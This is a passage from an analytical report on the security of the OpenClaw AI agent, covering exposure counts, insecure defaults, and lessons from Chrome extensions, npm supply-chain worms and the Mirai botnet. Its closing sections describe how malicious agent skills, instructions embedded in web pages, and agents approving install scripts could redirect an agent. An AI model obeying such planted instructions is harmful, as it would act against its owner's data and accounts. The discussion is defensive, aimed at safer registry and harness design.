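The study can't show whether anyone followed the advice. A comment may have helped hundreds of silent readers or nobody, and the researchers didn't ask the people who posted what they changed afterwards. They also looked for advice only beneath the 162 security posts, so they would have missed a warning in an ordinary thread about renting a server. The reports are people's own accounts, not confirmed vulnerabilities. A follow-up survey of the original posters would be an easy way to learn more.

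### Where the big exposure numbers come from

Many warnings included advice to owners to keep the control page off the public internet. Internet scans provide a rough test of whether that advice reached them, since anyone with a scanner can count the pages that are still exposed. However, the best-known counts measure different things.

The figure of 135,000 comes from *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a February story in The Register, which took it from the security company SecurityScorecard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the company's report that week counted only 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses counted more than once. SecurityScorecard also ran a live dashboard, which a later article quoted at more than 220,000, according to Penligent,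 another security vendor. If the dashboard added new installations without removing those that had gone offline, its total would have kept rising even if the number online had stayed the same.

A course by the Chinese learning community Datawhale later credited the 135,000 figure to a joint scan by Bitdefender, The Register and Admin By Request. The count was SecurityScorecard's, and The Register, a news site, had reported it.

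The figure of 500,000 installations, which Li and colleagues repeat, has a weaker basis. Claw Times traces it to a VentureBeat interview in which Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys' database live on 24 March. A week later, CyberDesserts searched the same database for installations that Censys had just scanned and identified as OpenClaw, and found 63,070. Seven eighths of the installations are unlikely to have disappeared in a week, so Maor's search probably matched much more than live copies of OpenClaw, perhaps including old records or pages that only mentioned the name.

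A public catalogue called the Exposure Watchboard has even larger numbers. AI Insight Log, in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, counted 250,586 entries, and Feedbagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* later gave 605,904. The catalogue lists whether each installation is active, which suggests that it keeps entries for machines that have gone offline. Cruz's figure of more than 30,000 is also a running total, but its counting method is well described. Bitsight scanned OpenClaw's usual port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections) once a day from 27 January to 8 February and counted every distinct installation it found.

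### Did the warnings bring the numbers down?

CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, partly because owners had heeded the warnings. But the two numbers come from different companies' scans. Censys' data alone give a different picture:

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | What the search matched |
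|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Software that Censys labelled as OpenClaw, on four ports |
| October | Over 54,000 | OpenClaw control panels |

The October figure comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Axios story. The January search left out pages with the name OpenClaw, though that name was only a day old. So exposure probably almost tripled in the two months when CyberDesserts reports that it halved. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* also describes growth. Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, says that the number of exposed machines usually falls after the first scan for a flaw, but that with OpenClaw it kept rising as new people installed the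 software.

The number seems to have levelled off after March. The difference between 63,070 and 54,000 is too small to mean much, since the searches differed. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that exposed AI software in general increased by 63% in nine months, but OpenClaw apparently didn't keep pace from the spring onwards. Better settings or fading interest in the project could explain that.

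A proper series of counts would use the same test every time, as Xu and colleagues did when they scanned for Ollama daily for a year. They counted a machine only if it replied as Ollama does. But their total of 152,137 addresses is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many machines were online at one time.

Most of the exposed control pages that Censys could reach still asked for a token, so an exposed page isn't necessarily open to strangers. An owner who closes the port is no longer counted, but the agent can still do the same things if it reads a malicious email. The counts therefore show whether owners followed one piece of network advice, and don't cover the other six groups in the Reddit study.

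### How owners switched the protection off

Sources disagree about which connections OpenClaw originally accepted by default. Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, reports that it automatically accepted connections from every network, including the public internet. Censys, Li and colleagues, and an advisory listed by GitLab all describe the default as local, meaning only programs on the same computer could connect. Cruz's description of the setup process supports them. The process asked each owner to choose between local access, access from any network, and access through Tailscale, a private network that only the owner's devices can join.

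The local setting probably protected far more people than any warning did. If OpenClaw had about 3 million monthly users in April, the 63,070 exposed installations would equal roughly 2% of that number. This comparison is crude because one person can run several installations and the user figure is uncertain.

Cruz shows how people ended up in the exposed group. An owner who wanted to reach the agent from anywhere could rent a server for about $5 and allow access from any network. When the owner opened the control page from home, an error would appear because the browser blocked OpenClaw from verifying the device over an unencrypted connection. The error message listed Tailscale or a local connection as solutions. It also included `allowInsecureAuth`, the setting that turned the check off, which a frustrated beginner could copy to get past the error.

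OpenClaw still asked for a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a". Some owners instead put a reverse proxy, a program that passes along visitors' requests, in front of OpenClaw. Every visitor then appeared to be on the same computer as OpenClaw, which could remove the password check altogether. Cruz quotes another research team that set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes, so a warning that arrived five days later could easily be too late.

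### Defaults reach people who read nothing

A security warning helps only the owners who receive it, understand it and act on it, while a safe default protects everyone who doesn't turn it off. In a hypothetical case, if a warning reaches 40 of 100 owners, half of those understand it, and half of that group act on it, 10 owners are safer. A safe default protects all 100 from the first day, and if 30 turn it off for convenience, 70 are still protected.

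Many users do change some defaults. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most users set OpenClaw's approval prompts to "allow always" for whole types of action. People who are interrupted by a prompt 20 times a day learn to dismiss it. Most owners lose nothing by keeping the local network setting, since they can usually talk to the agent through a chat app without opening the control page to the internet.

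A project can also remove a dangerous option entirely, but this protects only people who get the new version. The first version released as OpenClaw no longer let owners run the gateway without authentication. But Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot installations rise even after that release, and people who installed the older version could still choose to have no password.

Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build safeguards into the agent, because users keep recommending the same protections to each other to make up for those it lacks. This repetition is weaker evidence than they suggest, since people give similar advice about almost any software. Their conclusion still holds, because most owners will never see the advice.

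### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, moved some of this advice into the software. Pogorelec reports that setup now stops an installation that would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication, before anything on the machine changes. An owner no longer has to know that such exposure is dangerous. Because the check runs during setup, it may not help someone whose agent was already exposed. It also requires authentication but not a closed port, so a password-protected control page would still appear in Censys' October count.

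According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), another AI-written summary, the release added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. It also added a local store for passwords and keys but did not encrypt them on the disk, so someone who copied the disk could read them. Encryption would offer limited protection against an attacker who already controlled the running agent, because the agent has to be able to use the passwords.

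The release also added shared sessions, whose owner decides whether other people may read, suggest changes or take part. Pogorelec notes the developers' warning that these controls are not a security boundary. A family or small team could easily assume they are, since a setting that lets someone "read" but not "participate" looks like a security control.

OpenClaw's maintainers had already told GitHub that they hesitate to tighten defaults because users complained when they added restrictions. Those complaints are evidence of what people will tolerate, and Cruz's account of the error message shows what users do when they are blocked. If a sandbox stopped the agent from saving invoices to the right folder, many owners would look up how to disable the sandbox and never turn it back on.

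But complaints are a one-sided measure, because the people a restriction protects don't notice and don't write in. The argument is also weaker for untrusted code than for the owner's files. An owner loses little if a stranger's script can't read the whole disk, and could still allow it in the rare case that the script needs to. The maintainers could test this by turning the new sandbox on for some new installations and counting how many owners switch it off.

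Defaults matter more since OpenClaw 2.0 because owners now see fewer of the choices. OpenClaw says in its announcement that it cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the first setup, so that people can start talking to the agent sooner and finish setup in conversation. This spares beginners network questions they couldn't have answered, but it also lets an owner run an agent connected to a real mailbox without ever learning that there is a sandbox to turn on.

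## What worked for browser extensions and npm?

Registry rules, like safe defaults, protect people who never read a warning. ClawHub opened with very few rules, although the operators of two older add-on systems had spent years learning which ones help. Google opened Chrome to extensions in 2009, and npm has supplied JavaScript packages since 2010. Both let strangers publish software to millions of people, and researchers have measured some of the results.

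### Permissions limit the damage from honest mistakes

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements. Some extensions can read every page their user opens, including email and online banking. Chrome's designers assumed that most extension developers meant well but weren't security experts, so they required each extension to list its *permissions*, the browser features and websites it needs. Chrome blocks everything else. If a dictionary extension never asked for access to bookmarks, an attacker who takes it over can't read them.

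*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) tested this design on the 50 most popular extensions and 50 chosen at random. The researchers reviewed the code by hand and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, divided almost evenly between the popular and the random ones. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds the permissions.

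Without a permission system, each of those 27 would have given the attacker all of the browser's powers. With it, 12 still gave access to every website. Another eight exposed private data, such as browsing history, or a few important sites. Three exposed very little and four exposed nothing. Permissions therefore made a large difference in 15 of the 27 cases.

Relying on developers to follow good practice voluntarily worked less well. They could have avoided many flaws by loading scripts over encrypted connections and inserting outside text as plain text, which take no expertise, but 31 of the 100 extensions had at least one flaw because their developers did not do both. Carlini and colleagues calculated that two compulsory bans on unsafe kinds of script would have prevented 47 of the 50 most serious flaws. One of the bans would have broken 79 of the extensions until their developers moved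 some code into separate files, but none would have needed major changes. Partly because of this research, Google made a similar policy compulsory in Chrome 18 for extensions that used new features.

The study left out malicious extensions, and permissions protect users much less against them. A malicious ad blocker can request access to every page, just as a legitimate one does, so users see the same list of permissions when they install either.

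### Review, signing and removal

Google also looks for malicious extensions in its store. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, a system that combined automated tests with human reviewers and detected 96.5% of malicious extensions. Over three years it found 9,523 of them, nearly a tenth of all submissions, and Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation.

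Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million users and so did most of the damage. A detection rate doesn't reflect this harm because it counts every extension equally, however many people install it.

People outside Google kept finding more malicious extensions. DeKoven, Savage and colleagues identified over 1,700 in six weeks at Facebook, which could see what the extensions did to its users' accounts (*Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*). In 2020, Google removed more than 500 extensions that were stealing browsing data from millions of people, according to Naked Security's *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off*.

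*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses historical records of the store to identify extensions that contained malware, broke Google's rules or had known vulnerabilities. These extensions affected almost 350 million users and often stayed available for years, although about 60% of all extensions last only a year. This total is compatible with Google's high detection rate because it includes users of carelessly made extensions as well as malicious ones, and a few popular extensions can account for many users.

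Google now vets every new extension before publication. *It's not Easy* (2025) tested whether machine learning could catch what the vetting misses. The classifiers were about 98% accurate in the laboratory. They flagged more than 1,000 of 35,462 newer extensions, and the researchers could confirm 68 of those as malicious. The store's reviewers had missed all 68, but a moderator using these classifiers would have had to check many doubtful cases to find them, a problem ClawHub's moderators also face.

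Review achieves little if people can install extensions that never went through it. In the early 2010s, other programs often added browser toolbars that users had not clearly asked for. Google began limiting Chrome on Windows to extensions from its own store in 2014. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made *signing* compulsory in 2016. The store adds a digital signature to each extension it approves, and Firefox rejects any file that is unsigned or was changed after signing. A signature proves which store approved the file, but the store may have approved it by mistake.

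Compulsory signing also makes every user depend on whoever signs. In May 2019, Mozilla let one of its certificates expire, and Firefox turned off nearly all add-ons, including password managers and ad blockers. Mozilla needed several days to repair most installations.

Browser makers can also disable an extension remotely after people have installed it. Chrome and Firefox check for known malicious extensions and disable them even if the user hasn't heard about the problem. This protects current users, whereas removing a listing from a registry protects only future ones. But it also gives browser makers considerable power over other people's computers, and a mistaken decision reaches everyone as quickly as a correct one.

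### The Great Suspender changes owner

The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension that saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep. It had about two million users in June 2020, when its developer, Dean Oemcke, sold it to a buyer he didn't name. That October, the new owner released a version that could load code from an outside server. Some users noticed because the version in the store no longer matched the public source code. Google disabled the extension in February 2021.

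Reviewers would have found nothing wrong with Oemcke's version. But the buyer took over an extension that two million people already trusted, and Chrome's automatic updates delivered the new version to them. Reviewers could also have missed the danger in the new version, because the owner could change the code on the server afterwards. Users found tracking code, but no proof of theft.

People had already seen this happen in January 2014, when someone bought a small extension called Add to Feedly and filled it with advertising. In Slashdot's *Chrome Extension Caught Hijacking Users' Browsers*, a thread about a 2016 case, one commenter argued that Firefox was safer because Mozilla reviewed every new version. An attacker would be less likely to pay for an extension if the harmful update might never come out. That argument is sound, but it requires enough reviewers to read every update. In 2017,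 Mozilla began publishing extensions after automated checks alone and had people review them afterwards.

*Manifest V3*, Google's current set of rules for Chrome extensions, bans code loaded from outside servers. An extension must include all its code in the package, where reviewers can examine it. Google announced the change in 2018 and finished disabling extensions built under the old rules for ordinary users in 2025. The ban blocks only one of the ways a buyer can misuse an extension, because extensions can still download data that changes what their code does, and a new owner can still submit a harmful update.

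Manifest V3 also left some users with weaker ad blockers. Ad blockers used to use their own code to inspect each web request and decide whether to block it. Most must now give Chrome a list of rules to apply instead. This reduces what a malicious ad blocker can do, but it also restricts some honest ones. The developer of uBlock Origin, for example, could offer only a more limited replacement.

Instead of buying an extension, attackers can steal the credentials used to update it. In December 2025, someone used a stolen publishing key to release a malicious version of the extension for Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency service. The update passed Google's review, and users lost about $8.5 million. Trust Wallet traced the key to Shai-Hulud, an attack on npm packages that had exposed its developers' credentials.

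Extensions for programming tools have the same weakness. Kurmi (2026), in *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours*, reports that a poisoned extension for the code editor VS Code led to a breach at GitHub in May 2026. The extension had 2.2 million installs.

### One npm package brings in 80 others

Users choose browser extensions one at a time, but npm installs most of the packages on a developer's computer automatically. A package's *dependencies* are the other packages it needs. npm installs these, then their dependencies, and so on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that the average package in 2018 named 2.8 dependencies directly but relied on about 80 packages altogether. Anyone who installed it had to trust about 40 maintainers.

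Chrome limits an extension to the permissions it has been granted, while an npm package runs with all the permissions of the program that uses it. Even a package that formats dates can read the same files and passwords as the rest of the program.

In March 2016, a dispute over a package name led the programmer Azer Koçulu to remove all his packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, contained 11 lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. So many packages depended on it, directly or through others, that developers around the world couldn't build their software. npm restored left-pad within hours, and within about a week it stopped authors from freely withdrawing versions more than a day old.

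Koçulu hadn't attacked anyone, but the incident showed how much one person could affect. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this influence by counting the packages that depended on each maintainer's work, directly or through other packages. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and 20 of npm's almost 200,000 maintainers reached more than half of all packages.

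Such concentration also means that protection takes less work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts, and that vetting the code of 300 packages would halve the number of unvetted packages behind an average installation. Keeping up with code changes would be harder. One new release of each of the 400 most popular packages contained over 100,000 changed lines in total. A full-time reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about eight weeks to get through them, and more changes would be released in the meantime.

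### A stolen account and a willing handover

In July 2018, an attacker got into the account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, a package that helps check JavaScript code. The attacker published a version with an *install script*, code that npm ran automatically when someone installed the package. The script tried to send files from that person's computer to an outside server.

Later that year, an attacker gained control of the npm package event-stream without stealing an account. The package was popular, but its maintainer no longer used it and accepted a stranger's offer to take over. The stranger added a dependency that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet. Nobody noticed for about two months. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 5,466 packages that relied on event-stream and found 1,165 other packages with at least as many dependents, so an attacker had many other targets.

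Requiring *two-factor login* makes maintainers prove their identity a second time, usually with a code from a phone. It would probably have stopped someone who had only the eslint-scope maintainer's password. It would not have protected event-stream, because the new maintainer could have used their own phone.

npm didn't require two-factor login until 2022, when it began with the maintainers of the 100 most popular packages. In the meantime, *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) had found another way into accounts. It identified 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses used expired web domains. Anyone who bought those domains could have received the password-reset emails and taken over 8,494 packages.

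Phone codes also have a weakness, because people can type them into the wrong website. In September 2025, the maintainer Josh Junon fell for a fake npm support email. According to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, the attackers put malware into 18 of his packages, which together had more than 2.5 billion downloads a week. A physical security key or passkey would have been safer than a code, because it works only on the genuine site.

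### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

A week later, a *worm* (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, which spread the worm further when other people installed them. Briefly gives a total of 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions.

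Two-factor login couldn't stop the worm, which stole tokens that skipped the code step. npm offered those tokens because many projects publish automatically, with no person present to enter a code.

Several larger waves followed. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same loop in each, which an attacker can start with only one account or token. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop infected keyv, a package for storing data, then spread to packages that relied on it and to many others. The Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) reports 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a much higher package count from the security company Aikido.

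*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a figure much larger than the number of computers that installed the worm. Three of the packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, account for almost all of it, since together they normally have about 451 million downloads a week, or nearly two billion a month. Most of those downloads would have been of clean versions, and a single installation can count three times because the packages depend on one another.

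### What npm changed, and what each change would have stopped

GitHub, which owns npm, argues that no single security feature can stop these attacks because each attack exploits several weaknesses in turn (GitHub, 2026). It has therefore tried to interrupt attacks at different stages.

*Trusted publishing* replaces a maintainer's long-lived npm token with temporary permission. The maintainer tells npm which automated workflow may publish a package, and that workflow gets permission each time it runs. A thief who copies every file from the maintainer's laptop finds no npm token to reuse.

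A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which source code and workflow produced a package. It lets people check whether a release came from the project's usual build process. It helps only if a person or program checks it and refuses packages whose record is missing or unexpected.

With *staged publishing*, an automated workflow can only submit a release, which a maintainer must then approve with two-factor login. npm version 12 also stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before it suggests a new release, but still proposes security fixes immediately.

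The table compares these measures with known attacks, with the benefit of hindsight.

| Measure | Would probably have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Someone with only a stolen password, as may have happened to eslint-scope | event-stream's handover; phishing that also collects the code |
| Trusted publishing | Shai-Hulud's reuse of stolen npm tokens | ChainDrop's takeover of keyv's release workflow |
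| Provenance record | Nothing alone, but it could expose a release made outside the usual workflow | The malicious keyv release, which came from the real workflow |
| Staged publishing | The keyv release, unless a maintainer approved it | event-stream, whose new maintainer could approve releases |
| Install scripts off | eslint-scope, Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop, at the moment of installation | event-stream, which ran as part of a normal program |
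| Three-day wait | Malicious releases that researchers find within hours | event-stream, which went unnoticed for about two months |

None of these would have prevented the left-pad failure, because preventing it required a rule about withdrawing packages. event-stream is the hardest case. The attacker had become the legitimate maintainer, so only someone who examined the new code or the new maintainer could have stopped the attack.

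ChainDrop shows the limits of trusted publishing. The attackers took control of keyv's automated release process and published malware through the trusted route, so any provenance record for it would have been accurate.

ChainDrop also relied on an install script, although npm version 12 already blocked such scripts by default. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) gives that version's release date as 8 July 2026. Developers who had upgraded were probably safe from the install-script step unless they had allowed the script, and the worm spread among those who hadn't upgraded.

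### Attacks and rules in late 2026

Attackers adapted within weeks. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described a worm that spread in late September through npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It waited until someone ran the infected code normally, so a ban on install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. The ban still gives developers a chance to notice the package before its code runs, but many won't check.

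npm's malware scanning, introduced in July, had failed on an easier case earlier that month. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that Aikido had found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new releases, although researchers had already documented it. Slow attacks get through as well. In October, Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, described a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. A three-day wait would have made no difference to most of those downloads.

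GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) repeats a target of January 2027 for ending direct publication with tokens that skip two-factor login. Until then, projects can choose a token that can only submit releases for approval. A thief could still use such a token to change which version is labeled the latest on npm, directing people to an old release with known flaws.

Several smaller rules delay attackers or limit how long they have to act. npm blocks publication from an important account for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, which gives the owner a chance to recover the account. Smith (2026) reports in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* that a new permission to publish from a workflow now expires if nobody uses it within two days, so an attacker can no longer add one quietly and come back to it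 months later.

Programmers disagree about whether waiting periods are the right approach. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes one who bought the expired email domain of a package's sole author for eight dollars and could then have reset the password and shipped code to about 70,000 companies. A 72-hour hold does little good if the real author never checks the account. The programmer wants authors to sign packages with their own keys, as many Linux projects have done since the 1990s.

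Author signing would have prevented that takeover, because a new email address doesn't come with the old author's key. But another programmer replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too, and attributed Linux distributions' safety to delays and to how few people can publish. event-stream's maintainer could also have handed over the key. Signing would help with stolen accounts, but it would require many volunteers to manage keys carefully for years.

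npm's most effective measures are still optional. According to InfoQ, GitHub applied the moderate changes automatically but let each project decide whether to use trusted and staged publishing. The 31 careless extensions in the Chrome study suggest that many projects won't use them.

In October, GitHub also began testing a package firewall, which checks downloads for known malware before they reach a developer's machine or a coding agent. GitHub (2026) says administrators can set a waiting period and watch for packages whose provenance protection has weakened. The test is open only to companies that pay for GitHub's enterprise service, so it doesn't help people who run OpenClaw at home.

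### How long the rules took

| Problem | Known by | Response | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scripts in Chrome extensions | June 2011 | Compulsory script policy for extensions using new features | 2012 | Under a year |
| Sold extensions that turn harmful | January 2014 | No reliable rule | | Almost 13 years so far |
| Withdrawal of a widely used npm package | March 2016 | Limits on withdrawal | March 2016 | About a week |
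| Takeover of an npm account | July 2018 | Two-factor login for the most important packages | 2022 | About 4 years |
| Harmful npm install scripts | July 2018 | Scripts off by default | July 2026 | 8 years |
| npm package handed to an attacker | November 2018 | No reliable rule | | 8 years so far |
| Outside code in a sold Chrome extension | October 2020 | Manifest V3 | 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| Worm that publishes with stolen npm tokens | September 2025 | End of direct publishing by tokens that skip two-factor login | January 2027, if on time | 16 months |

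Some of these abuses had earlier, less famous cases, so the true delays may be longer. Google began planning Manifest V3 before the Great Suspender was sold, so its delay is shorter than the time Google spent working on it.

npm could limit withdrawals quickly because few authors needed to withdraw old packages. Install scripts were harder to give up. The 2021 study found that only about 2.2% of packages used them, but some of those were popular, and any change would break existing software. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) therefore gave developers warnings in an older version first, along with a command to list and approve the scripts they need. Those tools could have existed years earlier. For most of the eight years, the cost of delay fell on people who installed malware, while the cost of acting would have fallen on npm and its busiest users.

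A registry can block a method of attack before anyone is known to have used it. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with stolen access can't add malware to a version people already trust. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) notes that no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method. Like npm's limit on withdrawals, the rule caused little disruption, because few projects add files to old releases.

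### What carries over to agent skills

Remote removal would also work well for agent skills. A harness could fetch a list of banned skills every day and refuse to load any skill on it, as browsers do with extensions. OpenClaw's daily update check could carry such a list. Owners would need a way to override a mistaken ban, preferably one that a skill's instructions can't trigger.

The lesson of the Great Suspender applies directly to skills, because an owner's approval can cover versions that don't exist yet. A harness could record a fingerprint of the files the owner approved and request approval again if any of them change. The registry would also have to examine each update as carefully as a new skill. This would take more work but would catch an author who waits for a harmless skill to become popular before making it malicious.

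Manifest V3's ban on remotely hosted code would only partly work for agent skills. ClawHub could require every skill to include its full instructions, which would have prevented Moltbook from sending agents new ones. But a harness can't separate instructions from data in web pages the way Chrome separates scripts from images, so an agent might still follow instructions on any page that a skill has it read.

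Permissions are harder still. Chrome controls an extension's access to the user's data and can identify which extension is making each request. An agent's model reads a skill alongside the owner's message and other skills, so when it requests to send an email, the harness can't reliably identify whose instructions prompted the request. A list of permitted tools would restrict a skill more effectively if the harness ran each skill in a separate session with only those tools available. Even then, a skill for sending invoices needs access to the invoices and a way to send them, so it could send them to the wrong person without exceeding its permissions.

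Two-factor login, trusted publishing and provenance protect an honest author's skill from someone who steals the author's account. They would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published skills containing malicious instructions under their own accounts, and provenance records would have correctly traced those skills to them.

npm's concentration doesn't carry over either. Because npm packages depend on one another, vetting 140 maintainers could have halved one kind of risk. Most skills stand alone, so vetting a few famous authors would protect only the people who use their skills. A waiting period has a similar limitation, since it works only if somebody examines the skill during those days, and most ClawHub skills attract no visible attention.

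Turning off install scripts has no simple equivalent for skills, because a skill's instructions can tell the user to run the command instead, as the fake "prerequisites" in ClawHavoc did. An agent also weakens the npm rule. npm version 12 requires a developer to approve a script before it runs, but the approval is a command, so an agent that can run commands without confirmation can approve the script.

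## What did insecure connected devices teach?

Google and npm could tighten their rules because most extensions and packages reached users through their registries. Cheap internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers had no central distributor that could do the same. Dozens of manufacturers sold them, often with the same username and password on every unit of a model. Many devices accepted logins from anywhere on the internet, and they often could not receive fixes remotely, according to Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained*. Vervier and Shen's *Before Toasters Rise Up* points out that people had known about the default passwords and outdated software for many years.

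Buyers had little reason to demand better security. An attacker who took over a camera usually wanted its internet connection, which could help knock a stranger's website offline, and the camera's owner might notice nothing. Economists call harm to people who took no part in a sale an *externality*. It doesn't fall on the buyer or the seller, so neither has much reason to prevent it.

Suppose a unique password adds 50 cents to the cost of a camera, or $300,000 for 600,000 cameras. If attacks from those cameras would cost other people $10 million, the change is worth making. But each buyer who pays the extra 50 cents removes only one camera from the attack, and nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers. Buyers also couldn't tell a safe camera from an unsafe one in a shop, but better labels alone would not have given them a reason to pay more.

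### How Mirai spread

Mirai was malware that joined hijacked devices into a *botnet*, a group of machines under an attacker's control. Its operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until real visitors can't get through. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked Mirai for seven months and estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it peaked at 600,000 infected devices.

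A device infected with the Mirai malware contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted logins over Telnet, an old system for logging in to machines remotely. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the address and login details to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the device, and the newly infected device began searching for others. Some passwords on the list were obvious, such as "123456", while others belonged to particular products. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so Mirai could soon infect it again.

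The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. It had 11,000 devices within ten minutes, 64,500 within 20 hours, and between 200,000 and 300,000 in September.

On 21 September, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of data a second, 35 times the average attack on that site. It also hit the French hosting company OVH. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers were targeting gaming services rather than those sites, because the Dyn servers they attacked handled PlayStation's addresses.

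About half of the infected devices were in South America and Southeast Asia, while half of the victims were in the United States. The United States wasn't among the ten countries with the most infections, so it had at most about 2% of them. An American victim could do almost nothing about an infected camera in Brazil, and its owner had no reason to know about the victim.

### The code became public

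On 30 September 2016, somebody posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. Competing versions followed, and Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Different sets were behind the attacks on Krebs and Dyn. Rival operators removed each other's malware from devices and attacked each other's servers.

Between November and February, the researchers found 48 new lists of usernames and passwords. The most important change came on 26 November, when a variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. A ban on shared passwords would not have stopped this, because the exploit didn't involve passwords. The exploit helped push Mirai to its peak and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom.

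Deutsche Telekom could update its routers automatically, so it repaired them quickly with little help from customers. But attackers had got in through the same remote management that made the repair possible. Automatic updates need strong protection because a flaw in the update system can expose every device that uses it.

By late February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 infected devices. Three networks, in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil, accounted for around 30% of the decrease since September. Each lost at least 80% of its infected devices, which suggests that some network operators intervened. This decrease came before any of the main device-security laws took effect, so a later fall in infections would not by itself show that those laws worked.

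### The rules that followed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security features. A device that allows logins from outside the local network can meet this requirement if each unit has its own password or if the owner must create a new way of logging in before first use. The law sets no minimum strength for a password that the owner chooses, so it doesn't rule out the single letter "a", which OpenClaw once accepted.

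ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (EN 303 645), a European standard, covers much more. Its 13 groups of provisions begin with passwords, vulnerability reports and updates. It also tells manufacturers to make repeated password guessing impractical and to record a reason for each recommendation they don't follow. A draft of the current version stated that manufacturers owe a duty of care to third parties as well as customers, which addresses the externality directly. But BSI's *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, describes the standard as voluntary.

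Britain made three of the basic requirements compulsory. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, they apply to manufacturers, importers and retailers, and to companies that put their own brand on someone else's product. But California's law exempts companies that only buy and brand a device. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the British rules, sets out the penalties in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024).

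| | California's SB-327 | ETSI EN 303 645 | British rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force 1 January 2020 | June 2020 version; current version adopted September 2024 | In force 29 April 2024 |
| Passwords | Unique to each device, or a new login that the owner must create | Unique to each device, or chosen by the user | No universal or easily guessable defaults |
| Contact for reporting flaws | No specific duty | A process for handling reports | Manufacturers must publish how to report flaws |
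| Updates | No specific duty | Provisions on keeping software up to date | Manufacturers must publish the minimum period of security updates |
| Enforcement | Public lawyers only; the law states no fine | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day |

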